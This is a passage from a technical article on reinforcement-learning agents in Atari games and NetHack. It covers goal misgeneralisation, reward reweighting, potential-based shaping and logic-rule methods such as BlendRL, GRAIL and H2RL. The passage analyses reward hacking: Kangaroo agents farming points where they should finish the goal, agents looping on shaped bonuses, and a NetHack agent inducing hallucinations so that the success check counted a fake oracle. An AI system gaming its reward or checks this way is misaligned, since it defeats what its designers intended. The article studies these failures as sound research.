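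The same objection applies to PPO and IMPALA in *Seaquest*, but less to C51. If C51 delivered divers in the ordinary game, delivering them should have been easier without enemies, but its score fell to zero when the enemies were removed. It may have learned to collect divers only in scenes that also contain enemies, which would be a true shortcut.

Goal misgeneralisation and shortcuts are hard to notice during training because the agent's behaviour looks right until something changes. The *Pong* agent, for example, returns the ball and wins. In *Kangaroo*, the fault is there from the start, without any change to the game, and anyone who watches the agent for a minute can see that it isn't climbing.

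### Whether one label should cover both

Some researchers prefer a broad label that covers both cases, since the designer wanted the agent to complete a rescue and it fought enemies instead, whether because fighting earned more reward or because it never found the ladder. Ye and colleagues call the agents that stay in the corner fighting "misaligned" and their behaviour "reward hacking" without asking whether fighting or completing the rescue earns more.

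Skalse and colleagues give a more principled reason for not requiring optimal behaviour. They use "optimising" to mean a search that tends towards higher reward, whether or not it reaches an optimum. They point out that reinforcement learning often settles on suboptimal policies, and that better optimisation can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. A definition that covered only optimal agents would offer little protection against imperfect ones. This is a good reason to be cautious when choosing a reward, but it doesn't explain why a particular agent failed.

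A narrow label is more useful for deciding what to do next. Better exploration would not have fixed the *CoastRunners* agent, and might have helped it find a lagoon where it could score even more. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, letting people judge the agent's behaviour, and using many similar games to infer what racing games usually reward, all of which give the agent information about the goal that the score lacks.

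The *Seaquest* agents that suffocate near the surface need experience of surfacing, which novelty search can provide without adding a reward for air. The right remedy for *Kangaroo* is less certain, because better exploration may not be enough if staying in the corner yields a higher discounted return.

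## Changing the reward: reweighting and shaping

If the corner in *Kangaroo* gives the agent more discounted reward than the joey does, researchers can change the reward. A larger reward for the goal can change which behaviour is best, and a reward for intermediate steps can help the agent find the goal. Both changes are hard to make without creating some other behaviour that earns even more.

### Making the goal worth more

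In *GRAIL*, Shindo and colleagues trained agents on the full games with a reward of 20 for completing a level and 1 for every other scoring event, so the goal counts twenty times as much as it does under clipping. This weighting favors the goal less when compared with the games' own points. In *Kangaroo*, a perfect first rescue scores as much as 7.5 monkeys, so 20 is a clear increase. In *Seaquest*, a full load of divers scores as much as 15 sharks at first and about 67 later. If a delivery counts as completing a level, the fixed weight of 20 therefore values later deliveries less than the game does.

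Solving the break-even condition for the goal's reward gives the weight that makes a distant goal preferable. The table shows how many minor rewards the goal has to be worth:

| Distance to the goal | Punch every 20 decisions, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Punch every 60 decisions, $\gamma = 0.99$ | Punch every 60 decisions, $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 decisions | 7.8 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 200 decisions | 29 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
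| 365 decisions (a near-perfect climb) | 171 | 46 | 7.1 |

A weight of 20 is therefore too small for the full climb at the usual discount factor, but more than enough at 0.999. If the "step size of 1" in *GRAIL* means one decision per frame, the climb takes 1,460 decisions, and the joey would have to be worth more than 200,000 punches. In *Seaquest*, with a hit every 20 decisions, a delivery weighted at 20 is worth more than continuing to score hits only if it takes less than about 11 seconds, so it is not very surprising that BlendRL completed no deliveries in the full game.

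Even a sufficient weight on the goal reward may not affect learning. Suppose two PPO runs start from the same network and use the same random numbers, but one has a goal reward of 1 and the other 20. Until the agent reaches the goal, every reward and update is identical in the two runs.

Once the agent has made a first rescue, the larger weight helps reinforce the decisions that led to it, but not very far back. In PPO's advantage estimate, a reward of 20 that is 54 decisions away counts only as much as a punch that is 5 decisions away. Very large weights also bring back the large prediction errors that led researchers to clip rewards. Shindo and colleagues cap the gradient of each update, so a reward of 20 doesn't necessarily change the network twenty times as much as a reward of 1.

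The most radical reweighting gives no reward for enemies. The corner then doesn't attract the agent at any discount factor, but the agent receives no reward until it finds the joey. *GRAIL*'s first training stage used this scheme. In some runs, the learned concept of being on a ladder responded mainly to the top floor, even when the concept was applied to a lower ladder. Shindo and colleagues suspect that the "disproportionately high reward" for reaching the top caused this. But if the concept came from this stage, the goal was the only reward, so a more likely reason is that the last ladder is the closest one to the goal.

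Reweighting also changes the task. An agent that maximizes the 20-to-1 reward may get a lower game score, which is a sensible trade if researchers care about the rescue.

### Bonuses for subgoals

A bonus for each floor would give the agent something to learn from long before it reaches the joey, but the agent can collect the same bonus more than once.

Suppose there are no monkeys, and the kangaroo earns 1 whenever she climbs to a higher floor and 10 for the joey. She has just reached the second floor. If going down the ladder and up again takes 40 decisions, repeating this forever has a discounted return of about 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Finishing a near-perfect climb takes about 243 decisions and earns her two more bonuses and the 10 for the joey, but the discounted return is only about 1.4, even if she goes back to the ladder afterwards. An agent that maximizes discounted return would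 therefore go up and down the first ladder for as long as the game lasts.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. According to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), the agent was rewarded for moving closer to the destination, not for arriving. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances and collected reward indefinitely. Circling produces a net reward if the agent gains more while approaching than it loses while moving away.

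Marklund and colleagues study this trap in an example with three states: a common state, a subgoal and a goal. An agent that tries to leave the common state reaches the subgoal with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step. From the subgoal, it can stay or move to the goal, which returns it to the common state. The true rewards are 0 in the common state, −1 at the subgoal and a large number $M$ at the goal.

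With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer tries to encourage progress by raising the subgoal's reward from −1 to 5, a full round earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the subgoal earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the new reward therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, any subgoal reward above 0.99, about one hundredth of the goal's reward, is enough to cause this.

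The paper's theorem covers designers who mix a state's *value* (the reward they expect to follow from it) into its *reward*. However small the share of value, the agent ends up stuck at the subgoal if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The theorem applies only to this example and to average reward without discounting. But Marklund and colleagues name two conditions that make other environments vulnerable:

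- some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often,
- other states have a high value and are easy to revisit, but their own reward is well below average.

*Kangaroo* fits both because each visit to the joey takes a full climb, while the first ladder is always close by and earns no points of its own.

An Atari agent got stuck on a ladder this way in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers trained the agent on a reward that a network had learned from people's choices between short clips of play. People prefer clips that show progress, so the learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues take the case from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), while Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, credits it to a 2017 experiment.

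In the 2018 study, agents persistently exploited learned rewards only when the researchers stopped collecting new human feedback during training. While people kept comparing clips, they could correct the reward after the agent began to exploit it. Van Roy describes another remedy, which is to assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of where it ends. A clip that ends higher up the ladder can then be preferable even if climbing the ladder earns no reward.

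### Shaping that cannot be farmed

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of bonus that cannot create such loops. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that says how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives, in addition to the game's reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over $T$ decisions, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

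$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^{t}\Phi(s_t)\Big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The terms between the first state and the last each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. In a very long episode, $\gamma^T$ shrinks the last term to almost nothing. In a shorter one, the designer sets the potential to zero at the end. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. The extra reward therefore changes every policy's discounted return by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

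For *Kangaroo*, let $\Phi$ be the floor number, counting the bottom floor as 0 and the joey's floor as 3. Suppose the kangaroo climbs to the next floor, waits for two decisions and comes straight back:

| Decision | What happens | Plain bonus | Shaping reward | Shaping reward after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the next floor | 1 | $0.99 \cdot 1 - 0 = 0.99$ | 0.990000 |
| 1 | Waits | 0 | $0.99 \cdot 1 - 1 = -0.01$ | −0.009900 |
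| 2 | Waits | 0 | −0.01 | −0.009801 |
| 3 | Returns to the bottom | 0 | $0.99 \cdot 0 - 1 = -1$ | −0.970299 |
| Total | | 1 | | 0 |

The total is exactly zero, and it would be zero however long she waited. (If the bottom floor counted as 1, the trip would earn slightly less than zero, but exactly as much as standing still at the bottom for the same time.)

The agent also loses its shaping reward when it succeeds. If the level restarts after a rescue, the potential drops from 3 to 0, so the agent receives −3 along with the reward for the joey. With the game's reward clipped to 1, the total for completing the goal is −2, because the −3 cancels what the agent received on the way up. Dying on the third floor gives −2 for the same reason. If a program ends the episode at each death and omits this subtraction, the agent keeps a net gain for dying high up.

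The shaping reward works like a first guess for the critic. With the extra reward, PPO's prediction error becomes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma\,(V+\Phi)(s_{t+1}) - (V+\Phi)(s_t).$$

This is the error of an ordinary agent whose critic predicts $V + \Phi$ instead of $V$. An untrained critic that predicts 0 everywhere normally gives a higher floor no extra value. With shaping, climbing the first ladder produces an error of 0.99, almost as much as the clipped reward for a punch, even if the agent has never found the joey. During training, the critic can correct the estimate supplied by $\Phi$ wherever it was wrong.

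Value can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on how the designer uses it. Marklund and colleagues' trap arises when the agent receives a state's value as reward every time it is there. If the designer knew the best possible value of each state and used it as $\Phi$, the shaped reward would equal, on average, the advantage of each action under the best policy. In a 2024 study that Marklund and colleagues cite, Knox and colleagues note that this reward preserves the best policies, but the agents they trained on a learned approximation of it did poorly in several environments.

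### Where shaping can help in Kangaroo and Seaquest

Potential-based shaping cannot make rescuing the joey preferable to punching in the corner if the discounted objective favours punching. On the earlier estimates, an agent at the foot of the first ladder can expect a discounted return of about 242 points from punching and 39 from endless perfect rescues. With $\Phi$ equal to the floor number, the starting potential is 0, so shaping changes neither figure. Multiplying $\Phi$ by a thousand doesn't help, because it increases the later deductions as much as the bonuses for climbing. To change the order, researchers have to change the rewards themselves or the discount factor.

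The guarantee applies only to the best policy, though, and PPO may never find it. If PPO generally maintains a habit of climbing once the agent has one, as it did for Ye and colleagues, shaping could teach an agent the habit even where the corner is theoretically better. Whether the agent would keep climbing after enough training is an open question, since nothing in the shaped objective stops it from returning to the corner.

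The floor number is also a rather crude potential. It gives no signal while the kangaroo walks towards a ladder, and Ye and colleagues' agent never reached the second floor. A potential based on the remaining distance along the route would reward each step in the right direction.

Shaping suits the oxygen problem in *Seaquest* better, because an agent that suffocates near the surface is doing badly at the objective it was trained on. Let $\Phi$ be the fraction of the tank that is full. Refilling it from one tenth then earns $0.99 \cdot 1 - 0.1 = 0.89$ at once, and the agent gradually loses this reward as it uses the air. Ye and colleagues moved the submarine to a random place after it surfaced, but that precaution would be unnecessary here because staying at the surface earns nothing extra. The divers present the same problem as the joey. A potential that counts the divers aboard could teach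 the agent to pick them up, but it would not make a slow delivery worth more than shooting.

### Rewards built from relations between objects

In their 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues tested extra rewards on their decision-tree agents, which they call SCoBots. The trees use relations between objects, such as distance and speed, and a designer can reuse these relations as rewards by giving each relation $g$ a positive or negative weight $\alpha_g$ and adding up the results:

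$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g} \alpha_{g}\, g.$$

The agents trained for 20 million frames with three random seeds on each of nine games. The study describes extra rewards for three of them:

| Game | Problem | Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo* | Agents fight instead of climbing | Movement along the route to the joey | The agents completed the level in every evaluation |
| *Skiing* | The reward for passing gates comes only at the end of the run | Position relative to the next two flags, and downhill speed | −6,530, against −23,004 without guidance |
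| *Pong* | Points are rare at first | Keeping the paddle level with the ball | A random agent scores about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230 |

A human player scores −4,336 in *Skiing* and random play scores −17,098, so the guided agent covers about 83 per cent of the distance from random to human play. The *Pong* figure measures only how soon an untrained agent receives its first rewards. The *Pong* agents stopped following the opponent's paddle because the paddle was removed from their inputs, not because they were given an extra reward.

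*Skiing* also shows how an extra reward can go wrong. The researchers first based this reward only on the horizontal distances to the next gate's two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, where it could keep collecting the reward without finishing the run. They then added the reward for speed, which discouraged standing still. With a potential-based version of the first reward, stopping between the flags would have earned nothing extra.

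The *Kangaroo* reward comes close to potential-based shaping. Its published code gives one unit for each pixel the kangaroo moves in the right direction on her current floor, and a fifth of a unit for each pixel she moves up. Moving in the wrong direction subtracts the same amount, so walking back and forth adds up to zero before discounting, an improvement on the bicycle's reward.

It still changes the task in two ways. The code leaves out the factor $\gamma$, so the agent can gain a little by moving forward now and back later. A gain of 1 followed by a loss of 1 twenty decisions later has a discounted value of 0.18. The code also sets the reward to zero at the start of an episode and apparently after a death, so the agent isn't penalised for the progress it loses when it returns to the start. Both changes favour climbing, which may partly explain why the reward worked. If training used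 the code's values unscaled, the whole route was worth at most about 510 units, or roughly the reward for two and a half monkeys.

The comparison with unguided agents doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because guidance also changed the agents' inputs and actions. The guided *Kangaroo* agents could choose among 8 actions instead of 18, and the relations they used covered only the two closest objects. In *Seaquest*, for which the study describes no extra reward, guided agents scored 2,411 and unguided ones 1,055, so removing unneeded inputs and actions can evidently make a large difference on its own. An experiment that changed only the reward would show how much of the *Kangaroo* result comes from shaping.

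To write this code, a designer also has to know that the floors are 48 pixels apart and that the route to the joey alternates between left and right from one floor to the next. The second and third screens have different layouts, so each might need its own version, and *Seaquest* needs an entirely different reward.

### Letting a program find the reward

In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues tried to avoid this manual work. Their program creates many short formulas that turn an observation into a reward, and trains an agent on each one. It ranks the agents by the total game reward each earns in an episode, then combines and mutates the formulas that trained the best agents. In *Amidar*, the only Atari game they tested, the method outperformed the alternatives they compared it with. One formula it found, for a simple helicopter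 game, has only 22 operations, but the researchers do not claim that a person can interpret it.

This kind of search discards a formula if it leads the agent into a low-scoring loop. In *Kangaroo*, however, ranking by score can favour agents that stay in the corner, so the program would have to rank agents by rescues instead, and at least some of them would have to reach the joey.

A language model is another possible source of rewards, because it already contains much knowledge about games. Delfosse and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues that uses Atari instruction manuals to produce extra rewards, and suggest doing the same for their own agents. Such texts would need care in *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*, because descriptions of both games can emphasize points over the rescue.

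### An exploit from two reasonable rewards

The clearest warning about such rewards comes from *NetHack*, a game in which the player explores a dungeon with many levels. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) asked the language model Llama 2 which of two game messages was the better sign. They trained a network to predict these preferences and used its output as a reward. Agents trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself.

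Many of the messages with the highest rewards, such as "The door opens.", describe steps that are likely to lead to something good. Rewarding them is close to rewarding a state for its value, which is how Marklund and colleagues' trap arises. To stop the agent from repeating one event, Klissarov and colleagues divided the reward for a message by a power of the number of times it had already appeared in the episode. Dividing by the count itself would lower the value of going up and down the ladder in the *Kangaroo* example from 2.0 to about 0.65, making it better to continue to the joey. But if an agent sees only the last four images, its input doesn't show how often it has already collected a bonus, so its critic would have trouble predicting the reward.

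The exploit appeared in a task in which the agent has to find a character called the oracle, who lives several levels down. The task gives a reward of 50 when the agent stands next to the oracle, and no agent trained on this reward alone made progress. With the language model's reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts. But it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

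1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mould appears.
2. Kill the mould and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Stand next to some other monster without attacking it.
4. Wait until the hallucination makes that monster look like the oracle.

The success check depends only on what the neighbouring character appears to be, so it counted the task as complete. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because neither reward produced the behaviour on its own. The loophole was in the task's reward, and training with the language model's reward enabled the agent to survive long enough to use it.

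Potential-based shaping would not have removed this danger, because it preserves the best policies under the original reward, including any that exploit a flaw in that reward. It may also make them easier to find.

The result also depended on how the language model's prompt was worded. With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, the agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. Other prompts were written to change the agents' behaviour. Asking the model to prefer combat raised the number of monsters killed by 150 per cent, and asking it to prefer going down the dungeon raised the number of levels reached by 17 per cent. For *Kangaroo*, a careless prompt could therefore reinforce the habit that researchers want to remove.

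Klissarov and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the task in which success counts only when the agent is not hallucinating. These agents still performed well, but they succeeded less often.

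## Adding logic rules to the policy or to its training

Changing the reward can favour a different behaviour, but the agent still has to discover that behaviour. A logic rule can make the kangaroo walk to a ladder before the agent has received any reward for doing so. The Darmstadt group has used such rules in three related methods. BlendRL keeps the rules in the policy while the agent plays, GRAIL also learns what the terms in the rules mean, and H2RL uses the rules only during training. H2RL has the strongest *Kangaroo* results, but its agents also had shaped rewards, modified games and probably much more training than the agents they outperformed.

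### How BlendRL chooses a move

A BlendRL agent contains two policies. One is an ordinary neural network that looks at the screen images. The other applies logic rules to OCAtari's list of objects. Shindo and colleagues, who presented BlendRL at the ICLR conference in 2025, list these rules for moving in *Kangaroo*:

- go up if the player is on a ladder and on the same floor as that ladder,
- go right if the player is left of a ladder on the same floor,
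- go left if the player is right of a ladder on the same floor.

BlendRL gives each condition a truth value between 0 and 1, rather than just true or false as in ordinary logic, so that training can adjust the rules gradually. A small function for each condition, the *valuation function*, computes this value from the positions of the objects.

Suppose the kangaroo is on the bottom floor with a ladder to her right. In the paper's worked example, "same floor" has a truth value of 0.9, "on the ladder" 0.3 and "left of the ladder" 0.8. (The paper prints the 0.8 for "right of", apparently by mistake, because the rule for going right needs "left of".) Multiplying the truth values of each rule's conditions gives $0.9 \cdot 0.3 = 0.27$ for going up and $0.9 \cdot 0.8 = 0.72$ for going right. If there are several ladders, the program checks the rule for each one and keeps roughly the highest value.

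Each rule also has a weight that training can change. In one trained agent, the weights for going up and going right were 0.73 and 0.74, which turned the two values into 0.20 and 0.53. Softmax then converts these into probabilities of 42 per cent for going up and 58 per cent for going right, ignoring the other actions.

That is a weak preference for going right over going up, given that the kangaroo isn't really on the ladder yet. Softmax over values between 0 and 1 can make one action at most about 2.7 times as likely as another. The version of the formula in Rößler's thesis allows larger weights, and a weight of 5 on both rules would make going right about nine times as likely as going up.

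Now a monkey approaches. A second set of rules, the *blending module*, decides how much control each policy gets. In the same trained agent, the rule "use the neural policy if a monkey is close" had a weight of 0.78, and "use the logic policy if nothing is around" had a weight of 0.11. The module converts the values of these rules into a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and the agent draws its action from the mixture

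$$\pi = \beta\,\pi_{\text{neural}} + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{\text{logic}}.$$

Suppose the neural policy would punch with probability 0.80 and go right or up with probability 0.05 each. If $\beta$ is 0.9 when the monkey is close and 0.1 when nothing is around, the mixture gives these probabilities:

| Action | Monkey close | Nothing around |
|---|---|---|
| Punch | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Go right | 0.10 | 0.53 |
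| Go up | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The agent fights while the monkey is there and heads for the ladder once it is gone. This division is sensible because it is hard to write good rules for timing a punch. However, the neural policy has control exactly when fighting can earn points, and the rules don't stop it from keeping the kangaroo where new monkeys keep arriving.

### How training can push the rules aside

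BlendRL trains the neural policy, the rule weights and the blending module together with PPO. The mixture formula shows which way a rewarded action pushes $\beta$:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(a)}{\partial \beta} = \pi_{\text{neural}}(a) - \pi_{\text{logic}}(a).$$

The movement rules don't include punching, so for a punch the second term is zero and the derivative is positive. Each punch with a positive advantage therefore raises $\beta$ in that situation. A successful step towards a ladder can lower it, but the agent gets the reward for reaching the joey much later and much less often than the rewards for punching.

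To keep both policies in use, Shindo and colleagues reward the agent for the entropy of the blend,

$$H = -\beta\log\beta - (1-\beta)\log(1-\beta),$$

which is highest at $\beta = 0.5$. Its maximum is 0.69 and its weight in training is 0.01, so it contributes at most about 0.007. A clipped punch is worth 1. The entropy bonus acts at every decision and the punch reward does not, but it is still a weak safeguard against a steady supply of monkeys.

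The *Seaquest* rules of a trained BlendRL agent fit this account. The blending rules that hand control to the neural policy had a weight of 0.98 near an enemy and 0.74 near a missile. Those that hand control to the logic policy had a weight of 1.0 when the submarine had a full load of divers, but only 0.02 when a diver was visible and 0.02 when oxygen was low. Such an agent would rely on its logic policy with six divers aboard, but much less when it needed to collect divers or go up for air. We might expect an agent with these weights to score high without making a single full delivery, as BlendRL did in *Seaquest*.

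Shindo and colleagues also show that their *Seaquest* agent relied mostly on logic early in training and increasingly on the neural policy later. They attribute the shift to the agent's progress, because more enemies appear as the score rises and the agent needs to shoot accurately. That is probably part of the explanation, but the same shift would appear if the agent were gradually giving up on rescuing divers and shooting sharks instead. Counting the divers it delivers to the surface during training would distinguish the two explanations.

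The valuation functions may also have contributed. As printed, the code for "close by" applies an increasing function to the distance between two objects, so it gives distant objects a higher truth value than near ones. The listing may be a simplified version of the real code. But Shindo and colleagues later mapped BlendRL's "close by enemy" function in *Seaquest* for their work on GRAIL and found it nearly uniform across the screen. If an enemy counts as close wherever it is, the neural policy gets control almost whenever an enemy is visible.

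Blending rules still seem to be better than none. When Shindo and colleagues replaced them with a neural network that chose $\beta$ from the screen images, the average return over ten random seeds fell from 186 to 92 in *Kangaroo* and from 40 to 18 in *Seaquest*. These returns are evidently not in ordinary game points, but unlike most comparisons in this area, this one keeps the rest of the agent the same.

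### Who supplies the knowledge of the goal

Shindo and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to write the rules and the valuation functions, and they present this as a way to avoid needing an expert. But the prompts already contain the solution. The *Kangaroo* prompts include an instruction that the player should climb when she is on a ladder and level with it, and an explanation that she has to climb ladders to reach the joey. The *Seaquest* instructions include surfacing once the submarine has six divers. GPT-4o translated these sentences into a formal notation and did not have to work out how to win the game.

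The language model's valuation functions also probably weren't good enough without human help. Shindo and colleagues and Rößler both describe BlendRL's valuation functions as hand-crafted by experts. In their enemy-free version of *Kangaroo*, agents scored 3,683 with the hand-crafted functions, but 1,112 and 910 with unedited functions from GPT-4o and Claude. Rößler calls the amount of human knowledge BlendRL needs one of its biggest limitations. To write "on the ladder" by hand, for instance, someone has to find the exact region where the game lets the kangaroo climb, which may take a lot of trial and error.

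### Learning what "left of" means

GRAIL replaces BlendRL's hand-written functions for spatial relations with small neural networks, which learn from play. For each pair of objects, the network receives only the horizontal and vertical distances between them, divided by the width and height of the screen:

$$v\!\left(\frac{x_{\text{player}}-x_{\text{ladder}}}{W},\ \frac{y_{\text{player}}-y_{\text{ladder}}}{H}\right)\in[0,1].$$

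Suppose one ladder is 40 pixels to the right of the kangaroo on her floor, and another is equally far to the right one floor up. On a screen of 160 by 210 pixels with floors 48 pixels apart, the network's inputs are about (−0.25, 0) for the first ladder and (−0.25, 0.23) for the second. In ordinary language, the kangaroo is left of both, but for the rule to work, the network has to give a high value for the first ladder and a low one for the second, which she can't reach from where she is. In *Seaquest*, the submarine can move freely in all directions, so "left of a diver" can apply at any depth.

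The game's reward is a poor teacher of this distinction. If going right turns out well, the agent can infer that it was left of *some* ladder, but not which one. Shindo and colleagues therefore ask a language model for a general version of each relation, in the form of a short program. During training, they compare the learned function with this template at 49 by 49 combinations of horizontal and vertical distance and penalise the differences. The total loss is

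$$L = L_{\text{BlendRL}} + \left(1-\gamma_{\text{CA}}\frac{t}{T}\right)c_{\text{CA}}\,L_{\text{CA}},$$

where $L_{\text{CA}}$ measures the disagreement with the template, $c_{\text{CA}}$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $t/T$ is the fraction of training that has passed. With $c_{\text{CA}} = 0.3$ and $\gamma_{\text{CA}} = 1$, the penalty has a weight of 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and 0 at the end. The template keeps the agent from confusing left with right early on, and the reward can then adapt the relation to the game.

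The templates needed that adaptation. GPT-4o's template for "left of a ladder" covered the full width of a floor but too little of its height. Claude's covered the height but stopped applying when the ladder was far away, so a kangaroo at the other end of the floor got no instruction to walk. *Kangaroo* agents using the learned functions scored 3,540 and 3,625 in the enemy-free game, close to the 3,683 scored with hand-written functions. Agents that learned the relations without any template scored only 1,280. Performance improved as the learned functions moved away from the templates.

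GRAIL had to learn the relations in a separate first stage because the agent can't tell whether a rule is useful until it knows what the rule's terms mean, and it learns those meanings only through the rewards the rule brings. Shindo and colleagues kept the rule weights fixed and the neural policy switched off during this stage, then froze the learned functions.

The rules, the list of relations and the list of objects still come from outside the agent. An agent can learn what "left of a ladder" means without discovering that ladders lead to the joey. The GRAIL agents that waited for monkeys at the edge of the screen also show that accurate relations don't guarantee that an agent will use its rules when enemies return.

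### Using the rules only during training

H2RL, short for hybrid hierarchical reinforcement learning, has its rules choose among whole skills instead of single joystick moves. Ye and colleagues published it in March 2026. The part that applies the rules is the *logic manager*, the logic-based controller whose games trained the climbing DQN agent described earlier. Training has four steps:

1. PPO trains a separate neural network for each skill in a modified version of the game.
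2. The researchers freeze these skills, and the logic manager chooses among them according to its rules.
3. A new neural policy learns to play alongside the manager, with a gate that divides control between them.
4. The researchers remove the manager, the skills and the gate, and PPO continues to train the neural policy in the ordinary game.

The first step involves a good deal of design. These are the main skills for the two games:

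| Skill | Reward during skill training | Main changes to the game |
|---|---|---|
| *Kangaroo*: climb | +20 for reaching certain positions | No coconuts; after losing a life, the kangaroo restarts on the last floor she stood on |
| *Kangaroo*: fight | +1 for scoring with a punch, −1 for losing a life | No falling coconuts; each defeated monkey sends the kangaroo to a random position |
| *Kangaroo*: avoid thrown coconuts | +1 for avoiding one, −1 for moving left or right | No falling coconuts; random starting position |
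| *Seaquest*: surface | +1.5 at the surface | No underwater enemies; random starting position |
| *Seaquest*: collect divers | +1 per diver | Unlimited oxygen |
| *Seaquest*: shoot or wait | +1 per enemy, −10 for moving up or down | Unlimited oxygen; starts in one of the four lanes |

Several of these changes remove obstacles that keep ordinary agents in the corner. The climbing skill earns rewards long before the kangaroo reaches the joey, and a failed attempt doesn't send her back to the bottom. The fighting skill can't learn to wait in one place, because each victory moves the kangaroo somewhere else.

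During the third step, the logic side has the policy

$$\pi_L(a) = \sum_o \pi_{\text{manager}}(o)\,\pi_o(a),$$

where $o$ stands for a skill and $\pi_o$ for the network that carries it out. The manager picks the single skill its rules favour most, so in practice the sum reduces to that skill's policy. The gate then mixes $\pi_L$ with the neural policy, much as BlendRL does. In *Kangaroo*, it favours the neural policy if something is near the player and there is plenty of time, and the logic side if nothing is near or time is running out.

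The rule about time lets the agent account for later consequences that its discount factor gives little weight. The gate can respond directly to the bonus counter before the critic has learned that a low counter is bad.

Unlike BlendRL's rules, the logic side of H2RL can also fight. A rewarded punch therefore doesn't automatically shift control towards the neural policy, because both sides may give punching a high probability. The skills and the manager's choices are fixed at this stage, so training can reduce the manager's influence but can't turn its climbing skill into another fighting skill.

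The neural policy learns from the mixture's moves. When the manager takes the kangaroo to a ladder and the next move turns out well, PPO raises the probability of that move under the mixture, and part of the adjustment goes to the neural policy. The neural policy therefore gets experience of the upper floors without having to find them itself. DQN and C51 don't need the mixture because they can learn directly from the manager's games.

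### The Kangaroo results

The next table includes the agents that Ye and colleagues used to test which parts of H2RL matter. The kangaroo starts on the first floor, and the joey is on the fourth. A dash means the paper gives no rate for that agent.

| Agent | Score | Second floor | Third floor | Fourth floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 14,592 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO with object data | 14,247 | – | 0% | – |
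| Skills chosen by a neural manager | 10,601 | – | 0% | – |
| Skills chosen by the logic manager | 2,238 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| H2PPO, logic manager and neural policy together | 5,351 | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| H2PPO, neural policy alone | 2,754 | – | – | – |
| H2PPO, neural policy after further training | 131,842 | – | – | – |
| H2DQN, trained on the manager's games | 114,665 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| H2C51, trained on the manager's games | 8,193 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

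The floor rates come from 30 runs each, so the logic manager reached the third floor in about nine runs and the full H2PPO agent in about 18. Adding a neural policy seems to help, although with five random seeds the difference could be due to chance. The scores are less consistent, since another table in the same paper lists 1,701 instead of 2,238 for the logic manager and 5,148 instead of 5,351 for H2PPO.

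The DQN scored about 51 times as much as the manager whose games it learned from. Q-learning makes this possible because it estimates the value of the best next action rather than the value of the action the manager took, so the network can combine a good start from one game with a good finish from another. The manager doesn't need to play well, as long as its games together contain the parts of a good one.

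Removing the rules from H2PPO roughly halved its score, to 2,754, so the neural policy had evidently not learned everything the manager and the skills could do. Further PPO training in the ordinary game then raised the score to 131,842. The paper gives no floor rates for this final agent, but the agent could hardly have scored so high without rescuing the joey repeatedly.

Its standard deviation is only 1,221 points, about 1 per cent of the score. A time limit could explain why the runs are so similar. Atari experiments often stop an episode after 30 minutes of play, in which case the agent would have earned about 73 points a second. That rate is plausible, since the earlier estimate for a perfect climber was about 60 points a second, excluding points from fruit and monkeys.

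The pattern was similar in the version of *Kangaroo* with continuous joystick movements, where the logic manager scored only 557 and PPO 1,785, but H2RL scored 84,665. H2RL's standard deviation was almost 50,000, so some runs must have scored far higher than others.

### What the comparisons isolate

Ye and colleagues conclude that pretraining with logic is the critical mechanism behind these results. The agents in the corner showed that object data alone was not enough. If the neural manager had the same ready-made skills as the logic manager, those were not enough either. A manager that learns from the ordinary reward can keep choosing to fight.

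The logic manager differed because people had decided in advance when it should climb. The rules did contribute this timing, but it may not require logic. A timetable that switched from fighting to climbing every ten seconds would also take the kangaroo off the bottom floor and give the neural policy experience of the ladders. If an agent trained with this timetable did as well as H2PPO, then H2PPO's success would be due mainly to forced practice of climbing rather than reasoning about objects.

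The climbing skill is a bigger problem for the conclusion, because it is itself a neural network that PPO trained with a shaped reward and no rules. The paper does not test whether training this network further with PPO in the ordinary game would also produce a score above 100,000. The network would already tend to climb, as H2PPO's neural policy did before its final stage. If it reached that score, the shaped reward and the modified game would be sufficient without rules.

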